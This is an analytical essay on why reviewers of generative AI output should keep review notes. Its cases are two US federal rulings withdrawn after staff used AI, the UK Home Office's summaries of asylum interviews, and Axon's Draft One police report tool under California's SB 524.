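# Recording human review of generative AI output

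## What a review note records and why it is needed

Many offices now use generative AI models to summarise interviews, draft reports or propose scores. A person usually has to check the output before anyone acts on it. But the file often contains only the finished text, so a judge, auditor or inspector who opens it a year later cannot tell what the reviewer decided and what the model supplied. To prevent this, the reviewer writes a review note, which records what they checked in the model's output, what they found doubtful or missing, what they changed and why.

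### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings full of errors, and only in October did they confirm that their staff had used AI to prepare them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued his ruling on 30 June in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July, pausing a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools.

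The defendants' lawyers found the errors in both cases. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) wrote to Neals that the New Jersey opinion attributed to the defendants two quotations that do not appear in the cited sources, quoted words from court decisions that do not contain them, and reported that judges had denied motions to dismiss which they had granted. Grassley (2025) wrote to Wingate that the Mississippi order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the statute, and cited declarations (formal written statements of evidence) by four people who appear nowhere in the case. When the defendants asked for an explanation, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that no explanation was warranted.

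Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges on 6 October which tool their staff had used, how they had used it, what checks people had made, and which internal check had missed each error. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and without telling anyone, against an unwritten chambers policy. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public documents from the docket, the court's running list of filings in a case. Both judges said their courts had issued early drafts that had skipped the usual review. Until the judges replied, the public had only suspicion and one anonymous source, who had told Reuters that a "temporary assistant" had used AI in Neals's court.

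The reconstruction is still incomplete. Neither judge gave the tool's version, the prompts the intern or the clerk entered, or the output. Grassley had asked them to go through the errors one by one, but neither did; Wingate named a single root cause, a lapse in human oversight. Nobody outside Wingate's chambers can say whether the four unknown declarants came from Perplexity or from the clerk. Neither judge directly answered Grassley's question about whether anyone used a model on the replacement rulings.

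The original orders are no longer on the public docket as rulings. Wingate had his replaced on 23 July and declined to restore it because he feared that people without lawyers might cite it. His staff changed the 20 July docket entry to show the replacement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the replacement as a backdated "corrected" version. Neals had his opinion removed the same day and issued a new one on 19 August. Grassley wrongly complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. A footnote acknowledges that the court had issued a preliminary draft by mistake, but it does not mention the errors or AI. The clerks' offices keep copies of both originals under retention rules, and the defendants had also attached copies to their own filings as exhibits.

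Neals then put his ban on generative AI in writing and says he has strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printouts would expose an invented case or a false quotation from a real one. They would not have exposed the errors Grassley listed in Wingate's order, because the names of the parties, the text of the statute and the declarations are not in printed case law. The second clerk might catch those errors, but Wingate does not describe any written record of what that clerk looked at.

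Rules for whole court systems have so far focused on the duty to check AI output. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley in a summary that its interim guidance of 31 July 2025 recommends independent verification of all AI output and asks users to consider disclosure. The summary mentions no recommendation to record the verification. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that a statement of October 2026 requires the responsible judge in England and Wales to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A judge can check output carefully and still leave no sign of the check in the file. A signature is weak evidence that a check took place. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a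 trial judge who had signed an order without checking the citations the parties had submitted.

Disclosing AI use helps up to a point. The National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift* describes a standing statement that Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Illinois, has published on how she uses AI. Lawyers in her court can learn from it that she may use a model to edit or summarise, but not what she checked in a particular order.

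The danger in all these settings is silent replacement, in which a model's output settles a matter that a person should have judged, such as which evidence supports a restraining order, and nothing in the record shows it. Wingate maintains that the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning or the judgment on the merits, while Grassley calls them substantive. An outsider cannot settle that disagreement because no record separates what the judge weighed from what the draft already contained. A correct paragraph that nobody judged is also silent replacement. It can happen even when a reviewer reads the output, because, as *Bias in the Loop* (2025) argues from experiments with people correcting AI suggestions, receiving a suggestion changes how people process the information.

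### Three texts and a reason

To see what a person contributed, a later reader needs the source material the model worked from (the transcript, recording, file or data), the model's first draft before any human edit, and the final version the office relied on.

Suppose a housing officer uses a model to summarise a recorded call with a tenant who is behind on her rent. The tenant says that she missed March because her employer paid late, and that she paid April in cash and has the receipt. The model's draft reads "missed March and April", and the officer changes it to "missed March". Comparing the recording with the draft shows the model's error, and comparing the draft with the final version shows the officer's correction. Comparing the recording with the final version shows that the late wages and the receipt are still missing.

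Comparing the texts cannot show why the officer made an edit. She may have cut "and April" because she replayed the call, or because April fell outside the period the form asks about. The three texts are the same either way, but only in the first case has anyone looked into whether the tenant paid. An unchanged draft is even harder to interpret, because the officer may have checked every line and found it right, or may never have read it.

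Reviewers need to give reasons for corrections as much as for acceptances. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis of people working with AI, finds that people with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two would do alone (negative synergy). Some human changes must therefore make good output worse, so a reader who sees only that a reviewer altered a sentence should not assume the change improved it.

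Software can keep part of this record automatically. A system log records who ran the tool, when, and on what input. An edit history records which words changed, when, and by whom, but not why. In Wingate's chambers, a log would have shown who ran Perplexity and on which documents, and an edit history that began with the tool's output would have distinguished the clerk's words from the rest. Grassley could not have learned from either whether anyone had looked for the four declarants in the case file, and if not, why not. For that he needed a review note, which only the reviewer can write.

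Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a similar distinction for government agencies. Outsiders must be able to understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision and to identify the official or institution responsible for it. A log helps identify who is responsible but does little to explain the reasons. Caputo also gives a good reason to keep notes short. In American administrative law, distrust of expert agencies has long led to demands for more records and more reasons, and the accumulated procedure has itself become hard to understand. A recent revision of one number in an air-quality standard took three years and a 200-page preamble. A review note longer than the summary it covers would add to this problem.

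### Fluent text and missing facts

A language model writes a summary one word or word fragment at a time. It uses the source and the instruction to calculate how likely each word or fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Because the pick can involve chance, the same transcript may produce a different summary on a second run. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* describes such output as nondeterministic and potentially inconsistent. An office that throws away the first draft therefore cannot count on reproducing it from the source and the log.

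A language model's probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, given the text so far. They do not directly measure whether a sentence is true to the source, and the reader never sees them. A date that was by far the most probable choice looks the same on the page as one picked from five near-equal candidates. Hedges such as "apparently" come from the same procedure, so their presence or absence is only weak evidence of the level of certainty. Human writers also bluff, but a colleague who is unsure of a date will often leave a gap or a question mark, and a reviewer used to such signals may take their absence as a good sign.

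An omission is a fact in the source material that matters to the decision and is absent from the model's output. Omissions are harder to find than false statements because they leave the reviewer no text to check. The lawyers in the two court cases had such text, and they knew their own case. A reviewer who traces each sentence of a twelve-sentence summary back to the transcript can confirm all twelve and still miss an omission. To find it, the reviewer has to check the whole source against the summary, and so has to know the source, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. In summaries of asylum interviews, the missing fact may be the one the claim depends on.

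Attaching supporting evidence to the output does not solve this problem. The consultancy BCG gives the example of a system that checks whether permit applications are complete. It returns "yes" because the form and both supporting documents are there, and the reviewer sees all three, but nothing on the screen indicates that one of the documents may itself be incomplete. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* counts assuming that nothing is wrong because a system flagged nothing, without consulting easily available evidence, as the same kind of failing as following the system's advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify independently. In a review note, "read the full transcript" and "checked the summary's statements against the transcript" are therefore different entries,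 because only a reviewer who has read the full transcript has had a fair chance of finding what the model left out.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions too, where its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The traditional explanations are inattention and excessive trust. Conti (2026) adds people's understanding of AI and their professional expertise in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a systematic review of 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025.

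Expertise only partly protects people from the bias toward accepting AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of this bias from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The setting was artificial, and the suggestions were category labels rather than prose, as a summary would be. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, assured prose strengthens the bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

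*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides evidence on the other side. In this randomised trial in real clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper interprets this as evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring about the average note, but it does not rule out that individual errors got through. The notes also covered history-taking and physical examination, so these doctors had the patient in front of them, while a reviewer who has only a summary has less to check the output against.

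To look for automation bias across many cases, BCG suggests that an office compare how often reviewers reject output with how often the system was wrong in testing. If tests suggest that 20% of outputs will contain errors and reviewers flag only 5%, they are probably accepting some faulty outputs, unless the system has improved. The comparison doesn't identify which ones. A review note records a named person's specific claim about a particular output, and a reader who has the three texts can often test that claim. The claim can still be false, since anyone can type "checked against source" without opening the source.

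## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK ministry that decides asylum claims, began routinely using a language model to summarise asylum interviews on 27 April 2026. It says caseworkers must still read the interview transcript before deciding a claim. Campaigners and lawyers doubt that they always will. The published evidence cannot settle the disagreement because it consists of averages, surveys and samples, none of which record what a caseworker read for a particular claim.

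### From transcript to summary

A claimant qualifies as a refugee if they have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. In March 2026 the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, which explains that the caseworker must look at all the material facts, which come from the claimant's interview and information about the country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) notes that an interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more and that reading it puts a heavy mental load on caseworkers.

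The Asylum Case Summarisation tool gives a model the finished transcript and written instructions (a prompt), and the model writes a short new document for the caseworker. The Home Office describes this as extracting and summarising information. Johari (2026), in a commentary on refugee law, objects that a generative model reconstructs testimony instead of retrieving it. For example, if a claimant says, "My uncle told me the men were police," a search tool would return that sentence, but a summary might say that police came to the house. The summary would then present something she heard from her uncle as something she claims to know. If she later says she never saw a uniform, she will seem to have changed her story.

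The prompt determines much of what the summary includes, such as whether the model lists every incident or only the main ones. The Home Office has refused to publish it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, rebuilt the prompt, sat the interview himself and ran the model a hundred times to show how the summary changes. His prompt may differ from the Home Office's, so his test cannot measure how much the real tool's summaries vary.

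The model's name comes from outside the government's own publications. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies it as GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the Home Office runs through Microsoft's cloud service. The group's earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), says there is no guarantee that the prompt stays the same from case to case. A system log that stored the model version and the prompt with each summary could show whether the prompt had changed.

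A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions and policy for each country. All asylum caseworkers have had it since July 2025. In *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, Home Office minister Norris (2026) said that the department logs every question staff put to "the tool", apparently meaning the policy search. Such a log shows what a caseworker asked, but not whether they read the policy note behind the answer.

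### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested the summaries in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In the first eight weeks, from May to June 2024, 60 caseworkers received summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second eight weeks, from September to October, 45 received summaries and 15 did not. Everyone logged information on each case they handled, which produced records of 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group. The Home Office also surveyed the test group after each phase and interviewed 11 of its members after the second.

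Technical specialists read every summary before it went to a caseworker. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers dealt with those claims in the usual way. All the other findings on the tool therefore describe summaries that had passed this check.

Nobody outside the department knows what the specialists counted as inaccurate. The lawyers who wrote the March opinion could not tell whether the model had invented facts or summarised real ones badly, and Open Rights Group points out that the errors might cluster by nationality, language or case complexity. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request about the evaluation. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, upheld the refusal in June on the grounds that the material concerned policy formulation and included information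 provided in confidence.

On average, the test group reviewed each transcript 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, a saving of 32%. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and about 49 minutes with one.

The survey had very few respondents. After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers replied; after the second, only six did, and the Home Office left their answers out. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries appears to come from about six people. On the same basis, about 20 of the 26 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 11 said it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported that last result as less than half saying the tool gave them the "correct" information, which is a more damaging claim than the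 survey supports, because a caseworker who wanted a longer or shorter summary may have found nothing false in it.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers left references out of the pilot version to keep it technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a date had to search the transcript for it, and some of the caseworkers interviewed said they had saved very little time as a result.

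#### Decision quality

The Home Office says the tool did not affect the quality of decisions. It bases this on a sample of decisions from both groups that went through its ordinary quality assessment. Assessors upheld a similar proportion in each group, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision related to the tool.

The comparison could only have detected a large effect. The Home Office doesn't give the size of the sample, but a best case is easy to work out. Suppose that assessors had reviewed all 429 logged cases, and that they normally uphold 80% of decisions. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

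√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.047,

so chance alone could easily produce a gap of nine percentage points in either direction. A tool that spoiled one decision in twenty would be hard to spot. With only a sample of the cases, the range is wider still.

It is also unclear how an assessor could have attributed a mistake to the tool. An assessor who finds that a decision overlooks an important answer can fault the caseworker, but to trace the mistake to the summary, the assessor would need to see the summary and know that the caseworker had relied on it. The lawyers propose measuring a summary's quality more directly, by counting how many of the material facts in the transcript it includes and states correctly.

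The department is fairly open about the other limits. It did not choose the two units to be representative, and all its methods used self-reporting, so the results may reflect faulty memory and the views of those who chose to take part. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the numbers were too small to test for every characteristic. None of the 11 interviewees felt that the summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence against automation bias, which is hard for people to notice in themselves. The Home Office recommended fixing the limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and doing a full evaluation afterwards.

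### Checks since the rollout

Norris told Parliament in December 2025 that the tool would be fully rolled out in the new year. On 20 April 2026 he said that this had not yet happened. In one answer published on 28 April he said the tool was live, but in another published that day he described it as "not yet fully operational". A claimant whose case reached a caseworker that week could not tell from these answers whether a model had summarised the interview.

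The first of those 28 April answers responded to a question about how the department would keep summaries with errors or missing information from reaching caseworkers. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence, the regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and feedback arrangements that the department was still setting out. He did not describe any check on each summary before use. In the pilot, specialists screened the summaries before caseworkers received them. If that screening has stopped, caseworkers now receive the kind of summary that the specialists removed, and the finding of no effect on decision quality does not cover that situation.

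Most of what the public knows about the months after April comes from Open Rights Group. With the help of two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, it gathered answers to written questions, two letters from ministers and six responses to freedom of information requests. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and it sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. For instance, it says that the summaries have no quality assurance, but also that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of those generated between April and July.

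Illingworth reports that 203 summaries were checked and 45 failed. A further 139 reportedly passed, which would leave 19 with neither result, for reasons that are unclear. Specialists may have found these summaries borderline, been unable to open the transcript, or not finished marking them. The failure rate is 22% if the 19 are counted as passes, 24% if they are left out, and 32% if they are counted as failures.

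The 0.3% figure is too uncertain to use in calculations, because the total behind it appears to be an estimate. If the 203 summaries make up the 0.3%, the tool produced around 68,000 in about three months. Context puts the whole backlog of cases awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024 at 90,686, so 68,000 seems high unless staff ran the tool across much of the backlog or several times on the same transcript. Whatever the true total, the share checked was probably very small.

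The error rate in this sample is higher than in the pilot, as Open Rights Group says, but this does not show that the tool has got worse. The pilot's specialists read every summary from two units, whereas the later specialists read a small selection from the whole country, and the department has not published how it made that selection. If staff chose long or difficult interviews, the sample would exaggerate the failure rate for ordinary ones.

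#### The marking form

The two sets of specialists also seem to have applied different tests. In the pilot, missing information was one of the two stated reasons for removing a summary. The form specialists now use to mark summaries is unpublished. It reportedly includes a relevance score, which covers missing facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

If the reports are right, a summary could leave out the threat that made the claimant flee, state everything else correctly, and pass. The 45 summaries that failed would then have some other fault, and there would be more than 45 that a caseworker should not rely on. A summary that passed under this form might have failed in the pilot, so the true gap could be wider than the one between 9% and 22%. It could also be narrower if specialists now fail summaries for slips that passed in the pilot.

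It would make sense to let the marker fail a summary for a missing fact, because omissions are the errors that caseworkers are least likely to catch themselves. The argument for treating relevance more leniently is that marks would be less consistent. Two competent caseworkers can disagree about which facts matter to a claim, while they will usually agree on whether the transcript says March or May. The form should therefore require the marker to name the missing fact and the question number, so that another specialist could look it up and disagree.

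#### The error inbox

The department set up an email inbox for caseworkers to report problems with the policy search tool. The inbox reportedly received seven reports in four months. In April, Norris said that the department was working out the same approach for the summaries.

Seven reported errors is very few if the sample is representative. Even if the tool had produced only 5,000 summaries in that time, a 22% failure rate would make about 1,100 of them faulty. By BCG's test for automation bias, a gap that wide suggests that caseworkers either miss most errors or do not report them.

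It is impossible to tell from the number alone which of those explanations is correct. A caseworker who reads the transcript and sees a wrong date in the summary can use the right date without reporting the error, since writing an email takes time and does not help with the claim in hand. A caseworker who never opens the transcript will not report anything either, but has not done what the department requires. An email also does not by itself add a record to the claimant's file, so a lawyer or judge looking at the case later would not know that a caseworker had found a fault.

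According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may examine the tools. The inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up next year's topics, but would not confirm what it is considering. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

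### Does the summary replace reading?

Illingworth writes that the summary is what the decision maker "actually reads". The Home Office denies this. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that the tool is only an aid.

One reason for suspicion is that the 23 minutes in the department's headline result were saved on reviewing transcripts, so caseworkers with a summary spent less time on the claimant's words. They also have reasons to hurry. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* points out that the ministry has introduced time targets alongside the summaries, in a system with a large backlog, low morale and high staff turnover.

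But caseworkers could spend less time on a transcript and still read all of it. The Home Office designed the tool to help them familiarise themselves with a case, or refamiliarise themselves after a gap, and users described the summary as a refresher. A caseworker who reads all 50 pages once, and a week later reads the summary instead of leafing through the transcript again, saves time and still meets the requirement. Forty-nine minutes is also not obviously too short, since someone reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute would get through nearly 12,000 words in that time.

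Caseworkers with very different habits could also produce an average of 49 minutes. If two in three spent the usual 72 minutes on each transcript and the third went straight to the summary, the average would be about the same. Publishing the spread of the logged times would help, although it would not show what happened in a particular claim. A cluster of reviews lasting five or ten minutes would be hard to reconcile with the rule that everyone reads everything, while a uniform drop of about 20 minutes would fit the department's account.

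The complaint about missing references suggests that the time saved depends partly on how much people check the summaries. Those who looked for the source of a statement saved little time, so some of the 23-minute saving may have come from people who did not look. Adding references would make checking quicker but would not expose omissions. The department has said it could revisit the decision to leave references out.

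#### The ministry's reply and the legal opinion

In March, the lawyers said they had seen no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider the original material in full. They were also not satisfied that the department had technical measures and auditing processes to ensure that caseworkers did so. Norris's answer in April partly addresses the first criticism by stating the requirement plainly, but it offers much less on the second.

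The quality assurance framework asks whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. This may not cover the interview transcript, which is the department's own record and not something the claimant submits. If it does, an assessor would probably check whether the reasons for the decision mention the interview, and find that they do. But a caseworker who had read only the summary could have written the same reasons, as long as the summary was accurate on the points she mentioned.

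Norris also said that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. This is true in that the software gives no verdict. Martha Dark, the founder of the technology rights group Foxglove, told Context that the risk is that a person will decide a claim based on inaccurate information in the summary. That would be silent replacement, because the model's summary would determine which parts of the testimony counted.

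The lawyers argue that this could make a decision unlawful, because a caseworker who relies on a summary and neglects the transcript may fail to take relevant evidence into account or may decide on a mistaken view of the facts. They add that where a claimant risks torture or inhuman treatment on return, an assessment that overlooks material facts is unlikely to be rigorous enough for Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Their opinion is advice to a campaigning organisation and is not binding. The department could still answer them on the audit question with evidence, but a statement of what staff are required to do does not show that they did it.

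### What the claimant can see

Claimants may correct the transcript of their interview, but they are not allowed to see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that one exists. Norris said in April that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants and that this had not changed when it began using AI.

The Home Office could defend not giving claimants these summaries by comparing them to the notes caseworkers have always made for their own use, which claimants do not expect to receive. However, a model's summary may play the same part in a caseworker's decision without being any evidence that she read the transcript, whereas a summary she wrote herself would be some evidence, because she would have to read the transcript to write it.

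Withholding the summary from claimants also prevents the people best able to find omissions from checking it. Like the defendants' lawyers in the two American court cases, claimants know their own case, and would often notice within minutes if the summary had left out an arrest. The lawyers assessing the department's use of AI conclude that fairness entitles claimants to know that AI is being used on their claim and how, and to receive the summary. They also consider it a breach of data protection law if claimants cannot correct errors in the summary.

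If the Home Office shared every summary, many claimants would need a translation and a lawyer's time, and a dispute over the wording of an internal aid could delay a decision that did not depend on it. Sending the summary only with a refusal would avoid much of this, because claimants whose claims succeed have little reason to contest it. The summary would arrive too late to prevent a mistake in the decision, but in time for an appeal.

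The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reports that the people who wrote the opinion expect it to help applicants challenge decisions in which the tools played a part. But legal remedies are hard to use without some disclosure. Applicants may have to guess whether a model summarised their interview, and even those who know that one did can't say what the summary left out.

### A note that would settle one case

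Suppose a claimant says in answer to question 61 that, a month after she left the country, two men came to her sister's shop and asked for her. The summary omits this. The caseworker refuses the claim, partly because she does not accept that anyone is still looking for the claimant.

If the claimant's lawyer had both the transcript and the summary, he could show that the summary omitted the answer, but not whether the caseworker had never seen question 61 or had read it and thought the men could have been creditors.

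A review note on this claim might read: "I read the whole transcript on 9 June, including the claimant's corrections, before opening the summary. The summary leaves out the visit to the sister's shop (Q61). I gave the visit little weight because she could not say who the men were or what they wanted. The summary gives March as the month she left, but she said May at Q12, and I used May. I could not tell from Q30 to Q33 whether she was detained once or twice, and I treated it as once."

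The entry on question 61 is the most useful for settling the dispute, because the caseworker could not have taken it from the summary, which omits that detail. The claimant can also contest it on appeal by explaining who the men were. The entry on questions 30 to 33 reveals a doubt that might not otherwise be visible in the refusal, and a judge may think that the caseworker should have asked the claimant before choosing one detention over two. An entry that said only "read the whole transcript" would just assert that the caseworker had followed the department's rule.

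Some summaries will have nothing wrong with them, so the caseworker will have no omissions to note. She can instead give the question numbers for the facts on which she based her decision. As long as the summaries carry no references, she can only find those numbers in the transcript, so they show that she went to those passages, though not that she read the rest. If the Home Office changes the tool to include references, she could copy the numbers from the summary. She would then have to mention something from the transcript that the summary lacks, even if only a minor answer that she considered and found irrelevant.

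The note should also record whether the caseworker read the summary or the transcript first. A caseworker who starts with the summary already has an idea of the case when reading the transcript, and may overlook an answer that does not fit it. If the transcript is read first, the summary can serve as a refresher, as the Home Office intended.

The note is useful only if the file also holds the model's original summary and the version of the transcript it summarised. Otherwise, if a claimant corrects the transcript after the interview, nobody could tell whether the decision was based on a summary of the uncorrected text.

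A note like this might take five minutes, a little over a fifth of the average time saved in the pilot. Caseworkers in the pilot already logged information on each case for the evaluators, so the department could have them write a note for every claim. It would also rely less on the inbox, because specialists could collect the faults recorded in the notes and compare them with their own checks on the same summaries.

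## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

The Home Office does not show claimants the model's summary, so they cannot compare it with what they said. California has made a similar comparison partly possible in criminal cases. Since January 2026, when a model writes any part of a police report, the agency must keep the model's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. Draft One, the best-known product for drafting these reports, used to discard the first draft. A defence lawyer who obtains it can see which words changed before the officer signed. The draft does not show why they changed, and the officer may have supplied some of its original words.

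### From recording to signature

Draft One is a product of Axon, which also sells body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads the audio and speech-recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. She selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software then suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and she can type or speak them.

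A language model turns all this into a narrative, written in the first person unless the department chooses otherwise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes the model as a variant of ChatGPT. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the narrative contains a bracketed prompt beginning with "INSERT". The officer must fill in or delete every prompt before she can submit the report, and she edits the rest as she sees fit. She then types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail and believes it accurately represents her recollection. After that, she can send it to a supervisor or paste it into her department's records system.

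Departments can switch on two further checks. One inserts absurd sentences in the draft, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) reports that Phoenix inserts an error in every draft during its 90-day trial. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words.

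Neither check tests the narrative against the recording. An officer can find the squirrels by skimming, and moving words around counts as changing them. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, warns that an officer may check the first few drafts closely and stop after dozens that look right. Some officers may be unable to check a draft against the recording, because by default a new type of user account in Axon's evidence system can open transcripts and generate drafts but cannot play the recordings until an administrator allows it.

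### What the microphone misses

Draft One does not process the video. The transcript omits gestures, injuries, the distance between two people and the smell of alcohol unless somebody mentions them. It also omits what the officer saw and feared, which matters most when she has used force. EFF points out that if a report mentions a "threatening gesture", the officer may have added it or the model may have inferred it from the sound. A suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening could appear to be confessing.

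Axon advises officers to get more facts into the audio by describing what they see and do, repeating what people tell them, and translating aloud when someone speaks another language, because Draft One works only in English. This helps, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the source material. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the transcript will contain those words whether or not the man reached, and the model has no video to check them against.

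The model can also get the spoken words wrong. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test in Australia in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who checked the footage said the woman had denied any threats. The officer was testing the tool on a past case and so had a reason to look for errors.

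Legislative staff argue in *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's bill, that AI that drafts police reports does more than transcribe the recording and may combine unrelated parts of it. They reject an Oklahoma City detective's claim that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard".

### The missing draft

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police records, emails, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept no record separating the model's words from the officer's. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed.

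Some departments could not find their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the disclosure that each one contained.

EFF opposes AI-written police reports altogether and accuses Axon of designing its product, Draft One, to avoid audits. Axon's product manager largely confirmed the charge as it applies to drafts, telling a roundtable that the company did not store them "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every version either. EFF replies that a word-processor draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. EFF's argument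 is stronger, because the officer can be asked about a sentence she wrote and later deleted, but nobody can question the model about one it supplied.

Axon defended its tool by pointing to the prompts officers must fill in, their signature and a disclaimer that they used the tool, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). These safeguards encourage officers to review the draft, and readers can see from the disclaimer that a model was involved, but none of them preserves the text the model wrote.

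The California bill, SB 524, would require departments to keep the first draft, and EFF said Draft One could not comply. But the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, said that Draft One already offered everything the bill required and that departments needed only to adjust its settings. The committee's analysis quotes this statement, as does the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), the analysis prepared for the September floor vote.

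The association was wrong about the first draft. Jesse Arreguín, the senator who wrote the bill, said that products could already add a disclosure, name the program, keep an audit trail and save the relevant audio and video, but he did not mention the first draft. After the governor signed the bill in October, Fresno's police told KVPR that they already had the disclosure, the signed acknowledgement and the audit trail, but were still working with their vendor on preservation. Axon then announced a feature for keeping original drafts, to be released in December 2025, which it would not have needed to add if the July product had already kept them.

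### What California dropped and what it kept

California's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as Arreguín introduced it in February, would have preserved much more than the final law does. It would have required departments to keep every draft, and the software to keep every change and identify who made it. By the July committee hearing, the bill required departments to keep only the first draft.

*California SB 524*, whose enacted text AGORA reproduces, added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. The Utah Legislature had passed a shorter law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, earlier in 2025.

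| | SB 524 as introduced | Section 13663 as enacted | Utah's S.B. 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Keep all drafts and all changes | Keep the first draft as long as the report | No duty |
| Audit trail | The user, anyone who made changes, and the video | The user, and any video and audio | No duty |
| Disclosure of AI use | On each page | On each page or within the text | Within the report |
| Sign-off | No duty | The officer verifies that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies the report's accuracy |
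| Legal status of drafts | Not covered | Not an officer's statement | Not covered |

Several summaries of SB 524 describe an earlier version of the bill. LCW's *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, written by a law firm for public agencies, says they must keep all drafts and identify who made edits. Both duties were in the February bill but are not in the statute. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department directive *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* refers loosely to "early drafts". FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* gives a narrower definition of the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence".

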